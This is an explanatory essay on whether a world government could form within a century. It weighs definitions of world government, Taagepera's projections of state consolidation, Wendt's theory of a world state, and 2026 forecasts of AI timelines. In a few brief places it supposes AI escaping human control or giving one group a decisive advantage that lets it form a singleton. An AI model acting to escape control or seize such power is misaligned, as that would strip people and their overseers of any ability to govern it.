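# Could a world government form within a century, and would it need a decisive technological lead first?

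## What would count as a world government, and how soon would it have to exist to matter for AI?

A world government is a single political authority over all of humankind. None has existed in the ordinary sense, but Dante argued for a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, Kant weighed a world republic against a looser federation of free states in 1795, and Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a body with sole control of offensive weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) groups critics by whether they consider such a government infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Only feasibility is considered here, particularly how soon a world government could form. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would like one global authority to manage its risks, but that authority would be of little use if it formed after the harm had occurred.

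### Sovereignty, anarchy and the monopoly on force

Sovereignty, in the sense Thomas Hobbes gave the word in 1651, is supreme legal authority over a population and a territory, together with the power to compel obedience. The modern world has close to two hundred sovereign states and no higher authority. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) describes it as the absence of any supreme authority that can use coercion to settle disputes or enforce law. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep most of their promises, but when one breaks a promise, the others must decide for themselves whether to respond.

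In a working state, that matter is already settled. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Criminals use violence too, but only the state may rightfully use it or license others to. The political scientist Alexander Wendt extends this idea, defining a world state as a "global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument, a world state could leave national armies, local politics and separate economies in place, and it would not need a single leader with final authority. It would need a binding procedure for deciding when anyone may use force, and a collective response to those who ignore the procedure.

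### A scale from weak to strong

Several arrangements lie between anarchy and Wendt's world state, and much of the disagreement about feasibility comes from people having different ones in mind.

| Form of authority | What the centre can do | Nearest existing case | Hold over the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination among states | Host negotiations, record promises, publish standards | Most of the United Nations | None beyond what they accept each time |
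| Specialised agency with inspectors | Check compliance in one field and report breaches | International Atomic Energy Agency | Access on agreed terms; punishment is up to other states |
| Federation with limited powers | Make and enforce law in a few listed fields | None worldwide; the European Union in part, for its members | Binding, but only in the listed fields |
| World state | Decide who may use organised force, and stop the rest | None | Complete in matters of force |

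A workable threshold for "world government" is authority over all states plus the means to enforce decisions on the strongest of them. A federation is the loosest arrangement that qualifies, and only if its powers reach its strongest members. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed something like this, in which central organs with coercive powers of law enforcement hold final authority in some areas and states keep it in others. Kant's "pacific federation" does not qualify, because he wanted it to secure each state's freedom without acquiring any power like that of a state. Nor do the leagues between commonwealths that Hobbes thought "profitable for the time they last".

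The United Nations fits more than one row of the table. Its General Assembly coordinates, and the atomic energy agency, which reports to the Assembly, inspects. On paper, the Security Council has powers that belong to a federation, since it can pass resolutions that bind every member and can authorise sanctions or war to enforce them. But each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any such resolution, and the organisation has no army except the troops that members lend it. The Council can behave rather like a government towards a small state without a protector, but it serves the five only as a place to meet. The United Nations therefore falls short of the threshold for these five states, which are the ones for which the threshold matters.

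Wendt regards this as the central weakness of every arrangement short of a world state. Such arrangements are usually called *global governance*, meaning the treaties, agencies and private bodies that do some of the work of government without a central authority that can coerce. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) quotes Wendt's description of the "key problem" with global governance as "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". The essay gives the European Union as an example. Its members have pooled a great deal of authority but kept decisions on defence for themselves, and the Union had no means of stopping Britain from joining the war in Iraq.

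Different authors use "world government" and "world state" to mean different things. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, sets a minimum for world government that includes compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, a global legislature with powers of enforcement, some centralised leadership, and complete disarmament of states. Wendt's world state lets states keep their armies, even though "world state" sounds like the stronger term. A claim that world government is "likely" or "impossible" therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

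### Two broader ideas: the singleton and the world system of governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a more abstract term, *singleton*, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that it could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

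A democratic world republic could meet this definition, and so could a world dictatorship. But so could a good deal that nobody would call a government. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that quietly enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves people alone, so that they hardly notice it. He also counts a moral code that everyone adopts because those who follow it treat other followers better, and even a world whose cultures have all converged on the same values. What these cases share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that defeat a crowd of independent powers. World government is then one type of singleton among many. (The fit is loose at the edges. Bostrom says that a government of the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and a limited federation that could not protect its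 own position would presumably fail his definition too.)

The breadth of the term matters because a singleton could arise without politics. It could instead arise from a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Bostrom's 2005 note describes a "decisive lead", won through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, that the leader could use to stop everyone else from catching up.

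Jebari and Adler loosen the concept in another direction, by defining it by what an arrangement achieves rather than what powers it has. Their "world system of governance" is any set of global political institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, establish an authority that its members see as legitimate for resolving their conflicts, and make international cooperation much easier. This includes anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state. They treat these two extremes as roughly equivalent in estimating the long-run risk of human extinction.

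That equivalence is open to doubt. A union of states so intertwined that war has become unthinkable may keep the peace as well as a world state does, while it lasts. But if its most powerful member can leave, the union is still anarchic, in the sense that no authority stands above its members. The difference would show under strain, for instance when one member believes it is about to win a technological race. That is the case that matters for AI, so a union that meets only the looser definition is less reassuring there than it is for, say, asteroid defence.

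### How the definition changes the answer

The limit here is a century from now, roughly 2126. If a world government means organised coordination among nearly all states, the world has had one since 1945. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* comes close to this usage, grouping everything from stronger agencies to a full world state under one heading, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that some writers think a world government already exists or is forming. If an inspectorate with real access is enough, the nuclear case shows that states can build one, at least for a single technology.

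The question becomes hard at the third row of the table, because a federation that can enforce even a short list of rules on the United States and China has no precedent. A global monopoly on force would require still more of both governments. Jebari and Adler expect their looser system within "a few centuries", which doesn't imply that it will exist by 2126. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he gives no date, and the answer for a singleton depends as much on technology as on diplomacy. People who confidently disagree about world government can therefore both be right if they are thinking of different rows.

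### The AI deadline

People who want a global authority over AI usually want it to prevent harm. In Jebari and Adler's analysis, competition between great powers drives an AI arms race, and mistrust between them leaves the technology under-regulated; a world system of governance would remove both causes. It could do so only while the race was still under way. Bostrom notes that a group with a decisive technological advantage might set up a singleton itself, whereas a singleton created beforehand could have spread the benefits more equally. To matter for these purposes, a world government would therefore have to exist before AI became powerful enough to give a group that advantage or to escape control altogether.

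Nobody can forecast that date directly, so forecasters predict milestones close to it. The best known is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems improving AI. People often use "transformative AI" loosely for any system with consequences on the scale of the industrial revolution.

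The slowest of the prominent recent forecasts comes from a large panel surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the median for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) is 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 20 per cent chance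 by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance only in the late 2050s. These last estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress, is at the other end. Its forecasts focus on milestones before AGI. One is the *automated coder*, which exists when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

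*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) sets out a simple model. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. On these guesses, *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

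The inputs are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to late 2027. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, about the lowest value that Kokotajlo finds credible, the same formula gives 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters say their dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Even within the group, Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

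Forecasts then shortened sharply in the autumn. On 5 November METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI itself. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a *superhuman AI researcher* likely in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As late as August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group said they had published in haste and that their modelling might contain errors.

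Outsiders cannot check the central number in the November evidence. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes fast progress very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and complains that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

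The technology writer Ramez Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. He also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter stretches of real research work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. His data and METR's come from different companies, so both findings could be accurate.

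Forecasters' track record suggests earlier dates than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In a small example from the panel's own survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Eighteen months of results on near-term capabilities cannot settle a forecast for 2050, but they are a reason not to rely on it.

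Company leaders keep shortening their estimates of when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October 2026 he was saying two to three. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, able in principle to derive general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in late November, Inc. Russia reported. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, and their estimates should be discounted as Todd's scoring suggests.

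Different definitions explain part of the spread. An automated researcher inside one laboratory could exist for some time before a cheap commercial system beat professionals in every desk job, and a panel that must agree that AGI exists will date it later than its first appearance. Such differences can hardly explain a gap of two or three decades, so most of it must be real disagreement about how fast AI will speed up its own development. Planning on either extreme would be rash, but even the slow panel's figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, which is soon by the standards of constitutional change.

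The shortest forecasts also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. An agreement among a few governments to slow it would push the deadline back, and would need only the weaker forms of authority, namely coordination and perhaps inspection. If states managed to reach such an agreement quickly, it could give them time to establish a stronger authority.

Whether a world government can form within a hundred years is a separate question from whether one can form before transformative AI. The first has a fixed deadline of about 2126. The second deadline depends on how fast the technology advances and on attempts to restrain it, so it may be only a few years away or past the middle of the century. A federation founded in 2090 would meet the first deadline but, on nearly every forecast above, would miss the second by decades.

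## What does the long-run growth of states predict?

Over five thousand years, the number of independent political units in the world has fallen to about two hundred. Estimates of the starting number range from tens of thousands to a million, depending on how one counts families and villages. If the decline continues long enough, only one unit will remain. Several scholars have estimated when this would happen by fitting a curve to the historical record and extending it. Most of their dates fall between the years 3500 and 5300, but the earliest projection, made in 1967, put the chance of a world state by 2125 at 40 per cent.

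### Weighing states instead of counting them

A plain count treats Nauru and China as equals. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoided this by borrowing a measure that political scientists use for party systems, where a parliament with two big parties and six tiny ones works much like a two-party one. His unit is the polity, meaning any political entity that answers to no other, and in practice he takes the patches of colour in historical atlases. The *effective number of polities* is the number of equal-sized states that would give the world its actual degree of political concentration:

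N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's dry land outside Antarctica (133 million square kilometres) and Aᵢ is the area of each polity. Taagepera's example is a system with four members whose shares are 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to 3,332 (2,025 + 841 + 441 + 25). Dividing 100², or 10,000, by 3,332 gives N = 3.00, so these four unequal members are as concentrated as three equal ones.

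Squaring weights each state by its own size, so small states barely affect the result. This helps with the ancient world, where historians know little about small polities. The areas Taagepera lists for the eight largest countries of the 1990s alone give an effective number of about 24, which matches his own figure for 1995. Only enormous mergers would change the number much. If Russia, Canada, China, the United States and Brazil became one country, it would hold about two-fifths of the world's land, and the effective number would still be about 6.

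The same formula works for population. Taagepera expects the population-based number to be lower than the area-based number, because large states form where people already live and so hold a bigger share of the people than of the land. It should therefore lie between 1 and the area-based number. With no other information, he uses the geometric mean of those limits as his estimate, which is the square root of the area-based number. Both numbers then reach 1 at the same time, as they must, because a state that holds all the land also rules all the people.

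### The trend and the next hundred years

Taagepera tested the simplest model of decline, in which the effective number falls by the same percentage every year. For land area, his best fit to five thousand years of data is

N_A = 1300 · e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. Its r² is 0.90, meaning that the curve accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the data. On this line the effective number halves about every 365 years. The population version, N_P = 31 · e^(−0.0008t), fits more loosely (r² = 0.68) and halves only every 870 years or so. The area line reaches 1 around the year 3800 and the population line around 4300. Taagepera treats these as the dates by which a single world state would have an even chance of existing. A slightly altered pair of lines that obeys the square-root rule exactly gives 3982.

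Actual values differ widely from the area line, but all stay within a factor of ten of it. A parallel line at a tenth of its height therefore marks the most concentrated world that the record gives reason to expect. That lower line reaches 1 around 2600, so Taagepera concludes that a world state is highly unlikely to appear, even briefly, before then. A world split into two equal halves could appear briefly by 2200 but does not have an even chance until 3400.

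Over a single century, the trend reduces the effective number only slightly, from about 28 in 2026 to about 23 in 2126 on the area line. The effective number was 24 in 1995. To fall from there to 1 in a hundred years, it would have to shrink at a rate of (ln 24)/100 ≈ 0.032 a year, about seventeen times the fitted rate.

Such a rate has a precedent. In the late twelfth century, when the largest state in the world covered only 2.3 million square kilometres, the effective number was close to 1,000. By about 1300 the Mongol Empire had brought it down to 30, a rate of roughly 0.03 a year for a century. But the Mongols started from an unusually fragmented world, with an effective number about seven times the trend value, and at their peak it was only three or four times below trend. The British Empire brought it about as far below trend in 1925. A single state in 2126 would be 23 times below trend,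 well outside the historical record.

### Why the projected dates differ by thousands of years

The anthropologists Raoul Naroll and Robert Carneiro both made projections, Naroll in 1967 and Carneiro in 1978 and 2004. Naroll's student Louis Marano published his in 1973. Taagepera reports several of their results, as does *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* (2010), by the sociologists Chase-Dunn and Inoue. Taagepera had also tried a different curve in *Size and duration of empires* (1978). Taagepera and Nemčok updated the effective numbers in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), and extended the figures for the largest state's share of the world in a companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024).

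| Projection | What it extends | When a single world state appears |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | The record of historical empires, assuming that some state always stays as large as the Soviet Union | 40% chance by 2125, 50% by 2200, 95% by 2750 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 and 2004 | Plain count of political units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | Combined area of the three largest states, on a curve that flattens | Well after 3000 |
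| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share held by the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population, about 5000 combined |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number and largest state's share together | 4600 |

The predicted date of a world state can shift by centuries depending only on the shape of the curve. In 1978 Taagepera noted that an exponential curve through the peak sizes of empires from 3000 BCE to 100 CE would reach Earth's total land area before 2200, but this curve overestimates the size of actual empires after 100 CE. He preferred a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, in this case the total land area. On that curve, the three largest states together would hold only 75 per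 cent of the land by the year 3000.

Carneiro's early date depends on the number of political units falling faster than it has so far. He estimated that there were 600,000 in 1500 BCE. There are about two hundred today, so the number has fallen by an average of some 0.23 per cent a year. At that rate it would reach one only after 4300, close to Taagepera's population date. To reach one by 2300, it would have to fall at roughly eight times its historical average rate from now on.

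Naroll's date depends on the failed assumption that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union itself to shrink or break up. Taagepera remarks that someone could have said the same about the British Empire seventy years earlier. The Soviet Union had 22.3 million square kilometres in 1945, and Russia was left with 17.1 million in 1991. Large empires have always alternated between growth and collapse, so a forecast that rules out collapse includes only the growth that leads to a world state.

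Without these two, the dates still span eighteen centuries, mostly because land and population give different dates. A small change in slope also moves the end point far when the line is extended another two thousand years. The slope depends partly on a guess about prehistory. Taagepera starts from an effective number of about a million before the first states, assuming bands of around ten people with a hundred square kilometres each, and he considers 100,000 a possible lower limit. A lower starting figure would make the line less steep and the date later.

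Taagepera and Nemčok write that "projections are not predictions". They think many outcomes are possible in the immediate future even if the long trend holds, because a hundred years has often been enough to change the number and size of states completely. They still call a single world state "highly unlikely much ahead of 3000".

### The reversal since 1925

Over the past hundred years, however, the world has become more fragmented. The area-based effective number of states reached its lowest value ever, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. It had risen to 19 by 1990, and the Soviet break-up raised it to 24. The population-based number rose from about 5 in the nineteenth century to 15 in 1995, partly because other countries' populations grew faster than China's. European governments ruled 64 per cent of the Earth's dry land in 1925 and rule 21 per cent now, most of it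 in Siberia, according to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, another chapter of Taagepera and Nemčok's book.

The plain count of states rose too. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, although part of the increase came from older states that joined late. Chase-Dunn and Inoue point out that decolonisation produced many small countries, so anyone who looks only at recent centuries will miss the longer trend towards fewer, larger ones.

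The fitted line gives an effective number of about 33 for 1925. The later rise to 24 left the world slightly more concentrated than the trend predicts, and decolonisation can be seen as a return to normal after extreme concentration. Further fragmentation would not raise the number much. Taagepera calculates that it would still be below 30 if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India.

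The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch raises a more serious difficulty in a short review of the 2024 book. Since 1945, he argues, a norm of territorial integrity has replaced the older convention that states may keep what they conquer. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and he considers further splits more likely than large expansions. Most of the consolidation in the record came from conquest. If states can no longer keep what they conquer, the process behind the curve has stopped, and even the year 4600 is too early a guess. The norm may not last, since it has held for only about eighty of the past five thousand years, but nobody can assume that it will fail within the next century in the way a world state would need.

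The measure also misses some arrangements that would count as a world government. Taagepera treats states as separate if the international community does, so he leaves Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe out of the Soviet total. A federation with binding powers only over nuclear weapons could have authority over every state while all of them were still recognised as separate, and the effective number would not change. These projections therefore apply much more to a world state formed by conquest or full merger than to a limited federation.

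### Three jumps, and whether there could be a fourth

Taagepera's smooth line averages over three sudden jumps in the size of polities. Around 3000 BCE, Egypt grew from a string of districts, none larger than about 10,000 square kilometres, into a kingdom of 250,000. Cities made this possible, because people in them could specialise and a ruler could direct the countryside from one centre. A ruler's reach was still limited, because a mounted messenger without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day, and governors more than a week's journey from the capital tended to become independent princes. For the next two thousand years, no empire went much beyond 1.3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 650 kilometres.

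The second jump came between about 650 and 500 BCE, when the Medes and then the Persians built an empire of about 5.5 million square kilometres. Taagepera attributes it chiefly to a new way of delegating power, through provincial governors whom the ruler could remove from office. Horse relay stations also made messages travel much faster, and *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)* (2024) puts more weight on these. This is the clearest break in the record, since the effective number had never been below 8,000 before it and has never been above 1,300 after it.

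Europe's overseas expansion after 1600 produced the third jump in the size of empires. The compass helped Europeans cross the oceans, and much later steamships and the telegraph held their empires together. But Europeans had conquered a great deal before the telegraph existed, and in 1978 Taagepera offered an explanation for those earlier conquests. When technology advances slowly, the neighbours of a conquering people have time to copy its weapons and methods. When it advances fast enough, the conquerors expand faster than others can copy them, and each new victim is further behind than the last. He considered the resulting empires unstable because they depended more on the weakness of others than on skill in organising, and they fell apart as the technology spread. Even the British Empire, which covered 24 per cent of the world's dry land at its peak, stayed above half its maximum size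 for only 110 years.

A constant-rate curve cannot predict a jump, so a fourth jump could make all the projected dates far too late. Faster communication is unlikely to cause one, because messages have crossed the world almost instantly since the nineteenth century, yet the effective number of states is higher now than it was in 1925. The remaining possible causes are new methods of delegating power or a new technological gap. Europe's technological lead resembled a decisive strategic advantage in its effect on weaker peoples, but several rival powers shared it, and none of them used it to absorb the others.

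There is also less unclaimed land left to absorb. Many of the largest empires owed their record size to thinly populated land, such as Mongol steppe, Canadian tundra and Australian desert. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any new record will have to come, in Taagepera's phrase, "from someone else's hide". Measured by population, the world's effective number had already fallen to about 5 around the year 100, when Han China and Rome were both near their height. It returned to about 5 only after 1800 and has since tripled. On this measure, political concentration has made no lasting progress for nineteen centuries, and the third jump does not appear. This suggests that much of the later decline in the area-based number came from states enclosing empty land, which has little to do with a government's ability to rule more of humanity.

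The area line deserves less confidence than its high r² suggests. Most borders carry over from one century to the next, so the data points are far from independent, and they all come from a single world history. The line also isn't based on a causal model. Taagepera chose a constant rate of decline because he had no theoretical reason to prefer a rising or falling one, and he wrote that extrapolations remain highly speculative until someone quantifies the underlying mechanisms. Writers who expect a world state much sooner, such as Wendt, who guesses 100 to 200 years, start from a mechanism instead of a curve.

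### Upward sweeps and the case for speeding up

Chase-Dunn's research group gets more cases out of the same history by dividing the world into regions. Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, start from the observation that the largest state in any group of interacting states rises and falls in a fairly regular cycle, usually returning to about its earlier peak. Occasionally one grows to about twice the old maximum. If the larger scale then becomes normal, they call the change an *upward sweep*, and if the size falls back, a surge. For the network of states that grew out of Mesopotamia and Egypt they list five upward sweeps: an Akkadian and Egyptian one, one that ran from Assyria and Persia to Rome, the early Islamic caliphates, the Mongols, and the modern colonial empires. (The Mongol case looks more like a surge on their own definition,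 since they describe it as brief and followed by a trough.)

The group has counted 24 upward sweeps across five regions since the early Bronze Age. Chase-Dunn and Inoue argue that these events account for the long-term growth of states. *Comparing World-Systems* claims only that they were "an important part" of it. Either way, steady exponential decline describes consolidation poorly, because consolidation happens in a few large changes separated by long periods without lasting growth. The chance of a world state in a given century therefore depends on whether the conditions for a sweep are present, which is hard to infer from the average rate.

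In most historical cases, a state on the edge of an older, richer region conquered its neighbours. Such a state had no enemy behind it and could concentrate its forces, as the Persians, Romans and Aztecs did. This has not worked in modern times. Chase-Dunn and colleagues observe that the leading powers of the past four centuries, the Dutch, the British and the Americans, earned their wealth through trade and new industries and fought to stop others from building an empire over the central states. Napoleonic France and Germany both tried to build one and lost. By 2010, Chase-Dunn and Inoue thought the succession of ever larger leading powers had also "hit a wall", because no existing state was big enough to replace the United States.

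They nevertheless hoped that significant democratic integration of the world could happen within three decades, and looked for ways to speed it up. They argued that technology speeds up every kind of social change, although laws and habits lag behind it. A cheap new source of energy might pay for a global state, as coal helped Britain's rise and oil helped America's. They placed most hope in an alliance between social movements and left-wing governments in middle-ranking countries, since new forms of power have often come from states outside the centre. As a thought experiment, they also considered the United Nations taking command of the American military, but conceded that this was very unlikely.

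The best historical evidence they offer is that every earlier advance in global organisation came after a leading power had declined and a world war had defeated its challengers. They refuse to plan for another such war, and suppose that a series of moderate ecological, economic and political disasters, spread out over time, might disrupt the present order enough to allow another advance. They give no example of smaller disasters having that effect, and they acknowledge at the end that they have not produced the plan they set out to write.

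Another objection is that a world state would lack the pressure that built its predecessors. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, start from the idea that selfish individuals do better within a group, while cooperative groups beat selfish ones. War between groups thus favours large, cohesive states, and a state with no rivals would slowly lose its cohesion. Chase-Dunn and Inoue reply that internal pressures also build states, and that war and economic competition could help create a world government even if they could not maintain it. That reply is sound about formation, since competition lasts until the final merger, but it leaves open whether the resulting state would hold together. The historical record of durability is discouraging. The median large polity has stayed above half its peak size for only 130 years, a figure that has not increased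 in five millennia, and those that grew fastest have tended to last slightly less long.

The map shows no sign that the growth of states has begun to speed up. Since 1800, between six and ten states at a time have held more than 2 per cent of the world's land, and three or four have joined or left that group in each half-century. By that standard, *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)* describes the years since 2000 as unusually quiet. Chase-Dunn and Inoue propose looking for early signs in the combined budgets of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. They would track that total against the size of the world economy and rank it among the revenues of national governments. This measure could detect a government growing above the states even if national borders stayed the same.

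## Do theories of international relations expect a world state at all?

Most theories of international relations do not expect a world state. Realists, who see states as rivals for power and security, expect anarchy to last because states tend to combine against whichever of them is becoming too strong. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued in 1979 that this happens even if nobody plans it, since states that fail to balance against threats eventually disappear. Liberals expect more peace but no world government, because they think trade, democracy and international institutions can lead states to cooperate without an authority above them. Kant and Hegel believed that history has a direction, but expected it to end with many states. Wendt disagrees with all of them, arguing that relations between states cannot become stable until there is a world state.

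### Why fear of war is not enough

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) first argues that weapons become more destructive over time under anarchy, even if no government wants to fight. A state cannot count on anyone else for protection, so it arms, and its neighbours arm in response. Each has a reason to seek a technical lead that might win a war, and rivals copy whatever works.

Wendt borrows the next step of his argument from Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist. Hobbes thought individuals should accept a common ruler because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. He did not extend this to states, which were much harder to destroy. Deudney argues that missiles and nuclear weapons have removed the difference. He compares older states to billiard balls and nuclear-age states to eggs, because an attacker can now destroy a state in a single blow. On this argument,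 states have much the same reason as individuals to accept a common power.

Wendt, drawing on the philosopher Gregory Kavka, does not think this reason is strong enough. A government that starts a nuclear war can expect its own destruction, so deterrence makes anarchy bearable. During the Cold War, both sides preferred the stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Trust is also a problem. Hobbes was defending obedience to an existing ruler, but before there is a ruler, nobody can rely on the others to keep the bargain, however much everyone would gain from it. Even an enforcer would need soldiers and police, and someone would have to keep the peace among them.

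Deterrence may be a bigger problem for Wendt's argument than he allows. In a later talk, he says that major war between states has become almost impossible. If that is true, destructive weapons give states a reason to leave anarchy but also make it safer to remain in it.

### Recognition and the five stages

Wendt thinks the missing element is a change in whom people count as "we". He attributes such a change to Hegel's *struggle for recognition*. To recognise others is to accept that they have rights, so that one must justify any harm to them. Wendt thinks people want recognition about as much as security and sometimes die for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because those denied it resist, and suppressing them takes substantial resources. It also fails to satisfy the stronger side. A master can force a slave to honour him, but he considers the slave's opinion worthless. Equal recognition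 lasts longer, and those who grant it to each other gradually come to see themselves as one group.

Wendt combines the two pressures in a sequence of five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | What Wendt expects to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; each treats the others as enemies | The strong conquer the weak, who later rebel, or equals exhaust each other and agree to coexist |
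| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, but also limited wars | Wars grow costlier, and citizens become less willing to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | A revolution produces an aggressor, and nobody has promised to help its victims |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | A member leaves and rearms, or the rest see that it always could |
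| World state | A common authority over the use of force | It lasts, barring shocks from outside |

The order of the stages is logical more than historical, so states may skip a stage or return to an earlier one. Wendt illustrates the move from a world society to collective security with three states. A and B live in peace and have stopped fortifying their common border. If C threatens B, A has a reason to help even though nobody has threatened A, because C's victory would put a hostile army on A's unfortified border. States that see this and form permanent alliances should survive better than those that don't.

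Wendt's stages have no timetable, but they give some idea of how far the world is from a world state. He treats the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 as roughly the point at which European states moved from the first stage to the second. Most of the world has gone no further in nearly four centuries, and he counts the Second World War as a relapse. Some regions are ahead, and he takes NATO's survival after the Cold War as a sign of real solidarity among its members. The world as a whole still has three transitions to make, and completing them by 2126 would require much faster progress than any since 1648.

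### Does recognition need a common state?

The last transition, from collective security to a world state, is the hardest to defend because collective security already seems to give everyone peace and respect. Kant stopped at about this point, with a voluntary federation, and many liberals still do.

Wendt replies that a sovereign state always keeps the right to change its mind. It can promise never to attack its neighbours and keep the promise for generations, but their safety still depends on its goodwill. The United States and Canada illustrate his point. They have been at peace for two centuries, yet in 2025 President Trump repeatedly suggested that Canada should become the fifty-first American state. Wendt argues that only an enforceable duty makes recognition secure.

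His own design weakens this reply. Since national armies could remain, other countries would have to respond with theirs if the United States defied the world state, as they would under collective security. The law would have changed, and perhaps people's loyalties, but the balance of force would be the same. Nor can any authority guarantee that it will never withdraw recognition. Governments have often stripped their own citizens of rights, and the victims of a world state could not flee abroad.

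Recognition may not even lead towards equality. Wendt distinguishes "thin" recognition, which is equal legal standing, from "thick" recognition, which is respect for what makes someone special, such as being a great power or God's chosen people. A government that wants recognition as a great power wants to rank above others, and equal membership of a world state would take that rank away. Wendt answers that contests for thick recognition never end but can become peaceful, as they mostly have inside stable countries.

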